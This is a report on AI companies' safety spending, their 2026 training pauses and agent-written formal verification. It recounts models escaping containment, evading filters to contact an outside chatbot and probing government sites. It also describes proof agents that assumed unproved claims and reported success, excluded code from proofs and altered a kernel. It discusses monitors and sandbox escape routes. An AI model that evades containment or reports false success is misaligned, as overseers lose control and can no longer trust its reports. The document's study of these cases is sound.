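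Trout also cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which 70 percent said safety research should get more or much more priority, up from 68 percent a year earlier. When the question listed biased decisions by AI as an example of a safety problem, about as many respondents wanted safety research to get higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that researchers see catastrophic risks as the neglected part of safety research. The difference in answers is small and could have other causes, and the survey measured opinions rather than spending.

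## Will companies turn their agents to safety work when the danger grows?

Several AI companies plan to leave much of the hardest alignment research to their agents. They would first build agents about as capable as good human researchers, then run large numbers of them to work out how to control even stronger models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published versions of this plan, as have researchers such as Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research.

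The plan to turn agents to safety work when the danger grows can succeed only if agents are able to do the research and companies assign enough of them to it. So far, it looks plausible that agents will be able to solve problems that have a trustworthy test, and doubtful that they will be able to solve the rest. Companies would also have to choose to use agents for safety research when the same agents could be building the next model or earning money from customers.

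### Why the share might stay at 5 percent

Most researchers at AI companies work on making models more capable, and a small minority work on safety. Suppose a company puts 5 percent of its research effort into safety. If it thought that most human-level researchers, whether people or agents, should work on alignment, it could start reassigning its staff today. Since it doesn't, the natural guess is that it will divide its agents much as it divides its people.

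Competition makes this guess more plausible. Companies often argue that they have to keep improving their models to keep up with rivals. When one of them builds the first human-level agents, its closest rival will probably be a few months behind, so the argument will still apply, both then and for the next model. There is no obvious point at which it stops applying before the models become dangerous.

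Companies would probably argue that today's models are too weak to justify switching their agents to safety work, while human-level agents will be close to dangerous. A perfectly altruistic company might push ahead now and switch later. But a company that never intended to switch would divide its effort the same way until then, so outsiders can't tell the two apart by how they divide it now. Critics therefore want companies to prove their intentions by putting safety first now.

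### Can a fixed share of a larger workforce be enough?

Another reply is that even if the share stays at 5 percent, this is not a problem. If AI speeds up capability research by doing the work, it can speed up safety research in the same way. The safety workforce would then become more capable as its problems got harder.

Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers and 950 capability researchers. Suppose also that learning to control superhuman AI takes 2,000 researcher-years of safety work, and building it takes 19,000 researcher-years of capability work. Without agents, the safety work would take 40 years and the capability work 20, so the company would build superhuman AI 20 years before learning to control it.

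If agents multiply labour on both sides by 100 and output rises in proportion, the safety work takes about five months and the capability work about two and a half. Both finish sooner, but safety still takes twice as long. To finish both at the same time, the company would have to give safety 9.5 percent of its effort, the same share as without agents.

A constant share can therefore rescue this company only if agents speed up safety research more than capability research. With the earlier labour exponents (0.55 for capability research and an assumed 0.8 for safety) and the same number of chips for experiments, the results depend on how much of the safety labour agents can do:

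| Case | Safety work takes | Capability work takes | Safety share needed to finish together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 40 years | 20 years | 9.5% |
| 100 times the labour, output rises in proportion | 0.4 years | 0.2 years | 9.5% |
| Earlier exponents, agents can do all safety labour | 1.0 years | 1.6 years | 3.2% |
| Earlier exponents, agents can do half of safety labour | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 17% |

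With the earlier exponents, 5 percent is enough if agents can do at least about 88 percent of the safety labour. That is possible, but it would be hard for agents that still struggle with research that isn't measured by a score.

The calculation also treats safety as a fixed amount of work, but some of it grows with the number of agents. At the 20 percent overhead that OpenAI reports for monitoring, a company that used 5 percent of its compute for safety could monitor only a quarter of its compute use, with nothing left for safety research.

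Once a company had human-level agents, it could also stop advancing capabilities for a few years and use the agents for safety work instead. This would probably help far more than holding the share at 5 percent. But the company would have to slow down when speed was most valuable. Past behaviour gives some idea of how likely that is.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

OpenAI had a version of this plan in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to build an automated alignment researcher and then scale it up with large amounts of compute. According to Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, the goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superhuman AI in four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then.

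It was never clear how much compute that was. According to Quartz, one person told reporters that OpenAI had not settled whether the team would get 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year, which is a quarter as much.

The promise was also tied to the chips OpenAI had in 2023, so it would cover a smaller share of the company's compute as OpenAI added more. If OpenAI's stock grew fourfold a year to reach the equivalent of 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024, it was about 50,000 in mid-2023. The promised fifth would then be 10,000, or 0.6 percent of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025. This estimate is rough, and "secured" may have included chips on order, but even a fully kept promise would probably have fallen well below a constant 5 percent share.

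OpenAI doesn't seem to have given the team the 20 percent of compute it promised. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the team never received this share and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OODA Loop repeats a similar account from a person on the team, who said OpenAI often refused even a fraction of the promised compute. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

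Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Goldman (2024) reported that the team's work would become part of broader research efforts. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By late August, at least eight more researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

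Most of the evidence about the chips comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have left on bad terms. But their accounts agree, and they make it hard to put much trust in a pledge that lets a company's leaders refuse each request. The accounts are weaker evidence about what a company would do in an emergency, because the danger still looked distant in 2023. A company that sincerely planned to switch to safety work later might also have kept safety spending low then, though it would have had no reason to promise 20 percent.

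### What OpenAI did after its models escaped

The summer of 2026 was a better test because the danger was no longer hypothetical after the Hugging Face break-in in July. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI cited both events as reasons to strengthen its safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18.

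*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by then the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, as described earlier, and moved resources toward safety. This fits the earlier figures on Astra's chips, so at least one company did turn a large block of chips to safety work when the danger became obvious.

OpenAI also paused training at a bad time for its business. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts OpenAI's revenue for April through June at $6.7 billion and its operating loss at $12.3 billion, up from $9.3 billion the quarter before. Anthropic's revenue for the same three months was more than $11.5 billion. If OpenAI had cared only about catching up, it would have had good reason to keep training.

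刘 also reports that some commenters suspected OpenAI was using safety to explain a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a pause was due to safety concerns or a bad run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release a new model soon, with the pause affecting only later ones.

The July incident also exposed a weakness in any plan to switch when the danger grows, because such a plan depends on someone noticing the danger. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

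Monitoring worked better in September. On September 20, a research model found a gap in the filters that kept it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

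KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI responded by suspending training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models, its second pause in three months. OpenAI planned to resume after checking its fixes and running more adversarial tests. It abandoned the model involved in favour of a new training run with better alignment. The pause ended on October 1.

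Both pauses interrupted capability work, but that didn't necessarily increase safety work. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, most of the chips this freed went to other models. Both pauses were also short, and each followed an incident. The deferral plan requires a company to keep most of its best agents on safety for months or years, possibly without an incident to justify it.

### Anthropic and the case for slowing down

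In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for the slowdown he called for in September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

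Amodei also explained why he thought slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even an extra year or two and used it for alignment.

This is a good defence of having waited, but it implies that the time for waiting is over. Yet Anthropic committed to only one of Amodei's three steps on its own, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Evaluators can check how a company uses its agents, but their access doesn't commit the company to using them differently. The other two steps depend on coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments.

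Anthropic attached a similar condition to the compute figures it published that month. It expects them to shift if companies coordinate, but it did not say in which direction or by how much. It probably means that safety would get a larger share. If so, the remark also suggests that Anthropic expects a smaller change while it is still racing, which is close to what the constant-share argument predicts. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns against judging its effort by compute alone, because safety research usually needs less of it than frontier training.

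On November 30, Anthropic went further without waiting for its rivals, postponing the main training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). More than 100 technical staff moved to alignment, security and related work, and no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. This is probably the best evidence so far that a company will move effort into safety before it has an accident of its own, although the evidence concerns staff rather than compute.

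In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. But Anthropic did adopt a rule that applies directly to its agents. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

The rule still allows the new model to do safety research. Suppose a company trains such a model every 90 days and normally has it spend 6 percent of its research time on safety. If the model did only safety research for the first 14 days, it would spend about 21 percent of its research time on safety over the 90 days. But the company could have its previous model continue capability research and give safety research no more chips than before.

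Amodei proposes a law requiring every leading company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic won't wait that long without guarantees that its competitors will too. Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would add only 84 days.

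Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives model-based estimates of the delay before two milestones. All are medians with wide uncertainty, and the figures for the waiting periods assume that they apply throughout the takeoff period:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
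| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay has an effect of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. All of this is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with help from AI, and calls the companies' plans for AI-assisted safety research "nebulous".

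Amodei also expects companies to do more because of what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. This could raise safety spending without a law. But Amodei admits that this approach works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence doesn't justify the speedup if even the most careful company falls far short of what safety requires.

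### Which statements bind anyone?

| Statement | What it requires | Who can change or drop it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20 percent of the compute secured by then, over four years | OpenAI, which dissolved the team |
| OpenAI's rules for dangerous models | Safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's evaluator commitment | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Anthropic |
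| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No capability research with a new frontier model for 14 days | Anthropic, which calls it an experiment |
| Anthropic's remark about its compute figures | Nothing, since it is a forecast | – |
| Amodei's proposals for legislation | Nothing unless they become law | Lawmakers |

Only the 2023 pledge set an amount of compute for safety. The others restrict how a company may develop or use a model, or let outsiders check what it does. A company could therefore follow all of them and still use only 5 percent of its compute for safety.

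OpenAI's rules for dangerous models have had the clearest effect so far, since they required the August slowdown on Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Eleven days after announcing the slowdown, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

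## What does it cost to prove software correct, and what have AI agents changed?

Agents do best on problems that have a trustworthy test, and formal verification has about the strictest test available, because a machine checks every step of the proof. For decades, these proofs took so much expert labour that very few programs had one. In 2026, agents wrote millions of lines of proof. Verification is now a serious competitor for the chips that AI research uses, though the proofs cover less than people often assume.

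### From specification to checked proof

Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. Someone first has to write a specification, and an obvious one is that the output must be in order:

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j.

The next step is to write a program and prove that it meets this condition for every possible input. But a valid proof could also be written for a useless program that always returns an empty list, since an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

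The specification is missing the condition that every number must appear equally often in the input and output. A weaker condition, that every number in either list must also appear in the other, would still allow a program to turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3].

Insertion sort meets both conditions. It starts with an empty output, takes the input items one at a time, and places each just before the first larger item already there, or at the end if there is none. The empty output is in order, and each step keeps it in order, because everything to the left of the new item is no larger and everything to the right is larger. Each step adds exactly one copy of one input item, so nothing gets lost or duplicated. This argument proves the sort correct for lists of any length, while testing checks only the lists somebody tried.

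A person or an agent writes the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle verifies that each step follows a small set of logical rules. If the proof skips a case, the checker rejects it. Users have to trust the checker and the specification, but not whoever wrote the proof, so the method suits AI agents well. Because checking is automatic, proofs are also useful for training models.

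Tools such as Dafny, Verus and SPARK instead split a program into many small claims and pass most of them to automatic solvers. This saves labour but adds software that users have to trust. Even a small checker can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean had a "soundness bug", the kind that can let a false proof through.

### What the seL4 kernel cost

The best data from before AI agents on the effort of proving software correct come from seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code. A kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware, so a single bug can compromise everything else. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20. Nearly half of the proof effort went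 into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

Klein and colleagues put the total at $362 per line, or $127 if a team did it again for a new kernel. These figures imply about $139,000 per person-year, which gives the other estimates in the table:

| | Person-years | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 code without the proof | 2.2 | about $35 |
| Estimate for a similar kernel built the ordinary way | 4 | about $64 |
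| seL4 code and proof | 22.7 | $362 |
| Code and proof, if repeated | 8 | $127 |
| Conventional high-level security certification | – | about $1,000 |

The certification figure is an industry rule of thumb, and Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, argues that certification gives less assurance than the proof. Verified code still cost more than ordinary code. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post about seL4, put the difference at a factor of two to three and attributed it to the labour of writing proofs by hand.

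The money spent on verification improved the kernel. Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and the proof work found another 144. The team still assumed, without proof, that the hardware, the start-up code and the hand-written assembly code were correct.

### A kernel proof for a few thousand dollars

The closest modern comparison is xv6, a teaching operating system with a kernel of 6,657 lines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify it in 102 days, as described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Among other things, they proved that when a user types "echo hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This holds for every order in which eight processor cores might act, even if the power fails along the way.

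The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or about 45 cents per line, plus some rented computers. The researchers' time would add about $12 per line if both worked on nothing else for 102 days at the same pay as the seL4 team. The subscription price may understate the cost of the compute. The agents read 172 billion tokens from stored context, which would cost about $86,000 at $0.50 per million. With labour included, the total would then be about $25 per line.

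Repeating the seL4 proof would have cost about $96 per line, excluding the cost of writing the kernel. So agents seem to have cut the cost of a kernel proof by a factor of four to eight, though both numbers are very uncertain. The two proofs also cover different things. The xv6 proof models the hardware in far more detail and handles several cores at once, but it doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another, which the seL4 team did in a separate proof.

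Agents wrote about 190 lines of proof for each line of xv6, compared with just over 20 for seL4. microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) had already criticised using this ratio to compare verified systems. The ratio is an even worse measure of cost when agents write the proofs, because the xv6 proof was far longer than seL4's but much cheaper.

The researchers put in few hours, but their contribution was hard to replace. They typed about 6,000 prompts, many as short as "finish the consoleintr proof", but they also designed the approach and repeatedly supplied the right abstractions. The agents verifying the file system first reasoned about every byte on the disk and got stuck, until the researchers made them work with files and directories instead. Several times an agent spent days producing lemmas without getting closer to the goal. A team without two experts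 in operating systems would probably have struggled.

### How far the results extend

Other projects suggest that the xv6 result can be repeated. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) had agents prove that each of 35 smart contracts already in use matches a readable description of what it does. Smart contracts are programs on the Ethereum blockchain that often control large sums of money. For the nine contracts with detailed records, writing the description took 1 to 5 hours and the proof took 6 to 35 hours. Four of the nine proofs needed no human input after the first prompt. In a similar project, *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), agents wrote most of 236,372 lines of Lean in fifteen days.

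Agents have also written verified programs from scratch. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used them to build encryption and secure-communication software in SPARK. Three of the modules took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 of model use. One of these took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in supervision but calls this single comparison illustrative. Most of the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors. Only a few simpler components are proved to compute the right answer.

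Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest effort. Working with Theorem, a verification company, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is about 1.5 million per library, which no team of people would have written. However, a security property is much narrower than full correctness, since a library can stay within its own memory and still return wrong results.

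Agents don't seem to need many specialized tools to prove software correct. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an ordinary coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote whole proofs in Coq (now called Rocq) and did better than systems built for the purpose.

Benchmark results are more mixed. Most earlier benchmarks, including Vericoding (2025), tested single functions or algorithms, and agents now do well on tasks of that size. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) verified 725 of 782 programs in a standard Dafny test set. Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects with fixed specifications and had them write the code and proofs in Lean within 90 minutes. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, proved 87 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects.

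The average project had about 63 specifications. If the agent had failed on specifications at random, it would have completed almost no projects, because 0.873^63 is about 0.02 percent. So the failures were concentrated in a few hard projects, where many proofs depended on the same facts that the agent never worked out. Newer models would probably raise the score, and so would longer time limits, since xv6 took months rather than 90 minutes.

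Agents' work in mathematics is further evidence that they can handle long proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code, and Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's author needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check the proof. Proving software correct often requires less mathematical insight but more detailed work, which agents can sustain.

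Checking a simplified model of a system can be a better use of compute than a full proof. In *Specula* (2026), agents build such a model and search its possible states for errors, at a median cost of $57 per system across 48 systems. This finds bugs but doesn't prove the code itself correct. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents fixing real software issues read about 200,000 tokens per attempt when working unaided, and about 438,000 when they had to write the specification, the fix and the proof. If that ratio holds elsewhere, verifying a small change roughly doubles the tokens needed to make it.

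### Choosing what to prove

When proofs are easy to produce, mistakes in specifications matter more. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this claim, but the evidence supports it.

One of Philipp's agents wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, and swapped two inputs in the formula for its encryption keys. The code still passed every proof, because nobody had specified the formula and so no proof covered it. The two computers appeared to connect, and the mistake showed up only when the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, a widely used independent version of SSH.

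Short specifications can also leave a lot out. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. This guarantee is valuable for a real compressor, but a program that leaves its input unchanged also satisfies it, so the proof alone doesn't show that files get smaller.

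Longer specifications leave less out but are harder to check. Anyone who wants to know exactly what the "echo" theorem means has to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line model of the processor, while the kernel itself is 6,657 lines. Formal statements are hard to check in mathematics too. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

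Agents can make this worse by looking for the easiest way to satisfy the checker. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some claims, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent began excluding code from the proof instead. An agent working on xv6 altered the kernel and added an assumption, which hid a bug the agent hadn't noticed. Checkers can list every assumption behind a theorem, so reviewers can catch some of this, but the list won't include a condition that nobody wrote down.

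The xv6 project nearly finished with a worthless theorem about recovery after a power failure. The proof assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk, so there was nothing to recover. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was complete.

### Modelling the machine and keeping proofs current

A proof about software also depends on a description of whatever the software runs on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small tests to compare their description of the computer with two simulators and a physical board, and found 35 differences. Many were harmless. But they had modeled the disk as handling requests in the order it receives them, while the simulated disk sometimes reordered them, so they had to change the model and redo some of the proofs. They also found a bug in the processor model they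 had taken from RISC-V International, which maintains the processor standard.

Agents can run more of these tests, but somebody still has to decide which behaviour to model. Philipp's proofs leave out timing, for example, and an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a calculation takes. Separate tools tested some of the modules for timing leaks, but testing doesn't rule them out. The proofs also cover only the source code, so a faulty compiler could still introduce an error. The xv6 and smart-contract projects avoid that risk by verifying the compiled code, which people rarely did by hand because it is tedious.

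The work of updating proofs used to be a major reason not to verify software that changes often. In seL4, one change to less than 5 percent of the code took about a person-year to re-prove. With agents, most updates now take little time or human effort. The xv6 team updated its proofs for new versions of the kernel 26 times, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. For one smart contract, agents repaired the proof in under two hours after the program changed, while the original proof took eighteen hours.

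Changing the specification is still slow. The longest xv6 update took 12.2 hours because the kernel gained a new check and its specification had to change too. When the researchers were strengthening specifications for the "echo" theorem, problems appeared one at a time, and each round took about an hour. Verification therefore suits code whose purpose stays fixed, such as encryption or file compression, much better than an app whose features change every week.

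### Can proofs make AI safe?

A company could prove that the software running its AI model is correct without learning whether the model is aligned. That software multiplies the model's internal numbers in the right order and picks the next token. It can run either a model that follows its developers' intentions or one that hides its aims. The two models differ in those numbers, so the same proof holds for both.

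Researchers can also prove some facts about a neural network itself. For an image classifier f and a given image x, they might prove that f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ that differs from x by less than some small amount. This shows that changes that small can't alter the classifier's answer for x, but the answer could still be wrong. Such proofs get much harder as networks grow. The bigger problem for alignment is that nobody knows how to specify "pursues the goals its developers intend" in a form that a checker could use, whereas two lines are enough to define a sorted list.

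Supporters of "provably safe" AI mostly want to prove properties of the systems around the neural network. A company could run an untrusted model inside a verified sandbox, or accept a program from the model only if it comes with a proof. A more ambitious plan adds a mathematical model of the outside world and requires a proof that the AI's actions keep the chance of harm below a set limit.

The xv6 work gives the sandbox idea some support. Its theorem shows that an unverified program can't corrupt the kernel from inside the sandbox or change any files except those it was given access to. This holds however sophisticated or malicious the program is, provided the hardware behaves as modelled. Testing can't give nearly as strong a guarantee, and agents have made this one practical for at least a small system.

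But the theorem doesn't limit what the program displays, so it could print a fake command prompt and trick the user into typing something harmful. Critics of provable safety worry about the same weakness on a larger scale. An AI model is useful because people read its answers and act on them, so a sandbox that blocked every harmful effect would block most of the useful ones too. Modelling the outside world is also far harder than modelling a disk. Researchers could compare the disk model with a real or simulated device, but they have no comparable way to test a model of how millions of people will respond to an AI's advice.

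Supporters reply that narrow guarantees are still worth having. For instance, a machine that makes DNA could refuse any order without a valid authorisation, and a proof could cover the software that checks authorisations. Critics answer that someone could tamper with the machine, steal an authorisation or use an older machine without the check. Both points seem right, since the proof would close off one route to a disaster, but its value depends on how easy the other routes are.

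Verification looks most useful for the ordinary security software around AI models, where the specification is fairly clear and failures have already happened. A proof could prevent a model from escaping through a memory error in its sandbox. But even if every proof about the sandbox were correct, the model could still escape if the rules allowed it to contact an outside service or if it persuaded an employee to help.

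## Who would pay for verified software when agents can write more code instead?

A software company that rents AI agents for a month can have them build new features, which bring in revenue, or prove that its existing code is correct, which protects against losses that might never happen.

Two projects from 2026 allow a rough comparison between verifying code and writing it. The agents that verified the xv6 kernel read about 26 million tokens from stored context per line of code. Other agents rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in a different programming language. They read 72 billion stored tokens for about 535,000 lines, or about 134,000 per line. At the Bun rate, the tokens read to verify one small kernel would have been enough to rewrite about 1.3 million lines.

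The ratio of about 190 to 1 is probably near the high end, because a kernel running on several processor cores is unusually hard to verify and the new Bun copied a program that already worked. For the small bug fixes in *SWE-Proof*, adding a specification and a proof only roughly doubled the number of tokens used.

### The buyer's calculation

A proof pays for itself when the expected loss it avoids exceeds its cost:

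f × p × L × T > C + m × T

- p is the chance per year that the code causes a serious failure, and L is the loss if it does.
- f is the fraction of this expected loss that the proof removes. It is below 1 because the specification may be wrong or the proof may not cover every kind of failure.
- T is the number of years the code stays in use.
- C is the cost of writing the specification and the proof, and m is the yearly cost of keeping them up to date.

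A bank might have 20,000 lines of core payment code and a 1 percent chance per year of a bug that costs $100 million. If a proof would remove 60 percent of that risk, it would avoid an expected loss of $600,000 a year, or $3 million over five years. The proof would cost $500,000 at about $25 per line, the earlier estimate for xv6 with labour included. If upkeep costs a tenth of that each year, the five-year total is $750,000, so the bank should buy the proof.

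A small web application that handles bookings for a few hairdressers might have 10,000 lines of code and a 2 percent chance per year of a $50,000 loss. A proof that prevented half of the expected loss would save $2,500 over five years but cost $375,000.

The table adds a less critical part of each system and shows what happens if proofs become ten times cheaper. All the inputs except the $25 are invented.

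| Code | Lines | Loss avoided over five years | Cost at $25 per line plus upkeep | Cost if ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's core payment code | 20,000 | $3 million | $750,000 | $75,000 |
| Rest of the bank's payment system | 200,000 | $1 million | $7.5 million | $750,000 |
| Whole booking application | 10,000 | $2,500 | $375,000 | $37,500 |
| Its login and card-payment code | 500 | $2,000 | $18,750 | $1,875 |

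The bank's core payment code was already worth verifying. Cheaper proofs make it worthwhile to verify the rest of the payment system too, so the bank would verify eleven times as much code. Verifying the login code also becomes worthwhile, but only by $125, which an hour or two of an expert's time would use up. The whole booking application still isn't worth verifying.

The rule assumes that the company can buy as many agent hours as it wants at a fixed price. If agents or their supervisors are scarce, the proof must also return more than the other work they could do. Suppose each dollar spent on new features brings in $3. The core payment proof returns $4 per dollar, so it is still the better investment. But verifying the rest of the payment system returns only $1.33 per dollar, even at the lower price, so the bank would earn more by building features. Agents that get better at writing proofs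 will probably also get better at writing features, so cheaper proofs alone may not move many agent hours into verification.

### What two companies bought in 2026

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using up to 64 copies of Claude at once to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, and says the team would never have spent that year on it.

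GitHub also used Copilot to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the rewrite took about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of lead engineer Stephen Toub's time, spread over three and a half months. Toub thinks a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents. The summary of his *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) states that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

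In both cases, the company would have skipped the project without cheap agents. Model use cost about 31 cents per line of old code for Bun and 15 cents per line of new code for GitHub. Verifying the old Bun code at $25 per line would have cost about $13.4 million, roughly 80 times as much as rewriting it.

Sumner relied mainly on tests and AI review to check the result. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. They make more than a million checks on each operating system. At least two other copies of Claude looked for reasons each change was wrong. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents translated all the code in about two days, but none of it compiled at that point. Most of the remaining time went into making it compile and pass the tests. After merging the new code, the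 team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began feeding random inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock.

This still missed 19 known bugs that the rewrite introduced, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that checked a condition and also did necessary work. In Zig the line always ran, but Rust left the equivalent line out of the released version, so some web projects stopped updating properly during development. Trying to prove that both versions behave identically would have exposed this bug. But such a proof would also have required the new version to keep the old one's mistakes, and the agents did copy at least one counting error from the Zig version.

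The rewrite did give Bun one guarantee that resembles a proof. Rust's compiler rejects code that uses memory after freeing it, except in blocks that programmers mark as unsafe, which hold about 4 percent of Bun's new code. Such memory errors were the main reason for the rewrite. A company worried mostly about them may find moving to Rust much cheaper than full verification.

GitHub's team replaced one component at a time while continuing to release new versions. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) mentions automated testing, human review and 128 code submissions. But *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. Rewrites suit this kind of checking because the old program acts as the specification, although Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour.

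Buyers may also struggle to tell a tested program from a verified one. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a rewriting tool for Claude that compares the old and new programs on the same inputs, adds unusual cases and can then label the result "PROVEN". This is fairly thorough testing, but not a formal proof that a buyer could recheck.

### Why shared code gets too little

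A bank that verifies its own payment code keeps most of the benefit. Millions of people rely on open-source code that none of them owns, so no single user keeps most of the benefit of verifying it. PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites according to Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), was an example of this problem in October 2026.

On October 21, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. In the first, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-finished data that PHP later treated as valid. In the second, a badly timed error could let one request use memory that had belonged to an earlier request.

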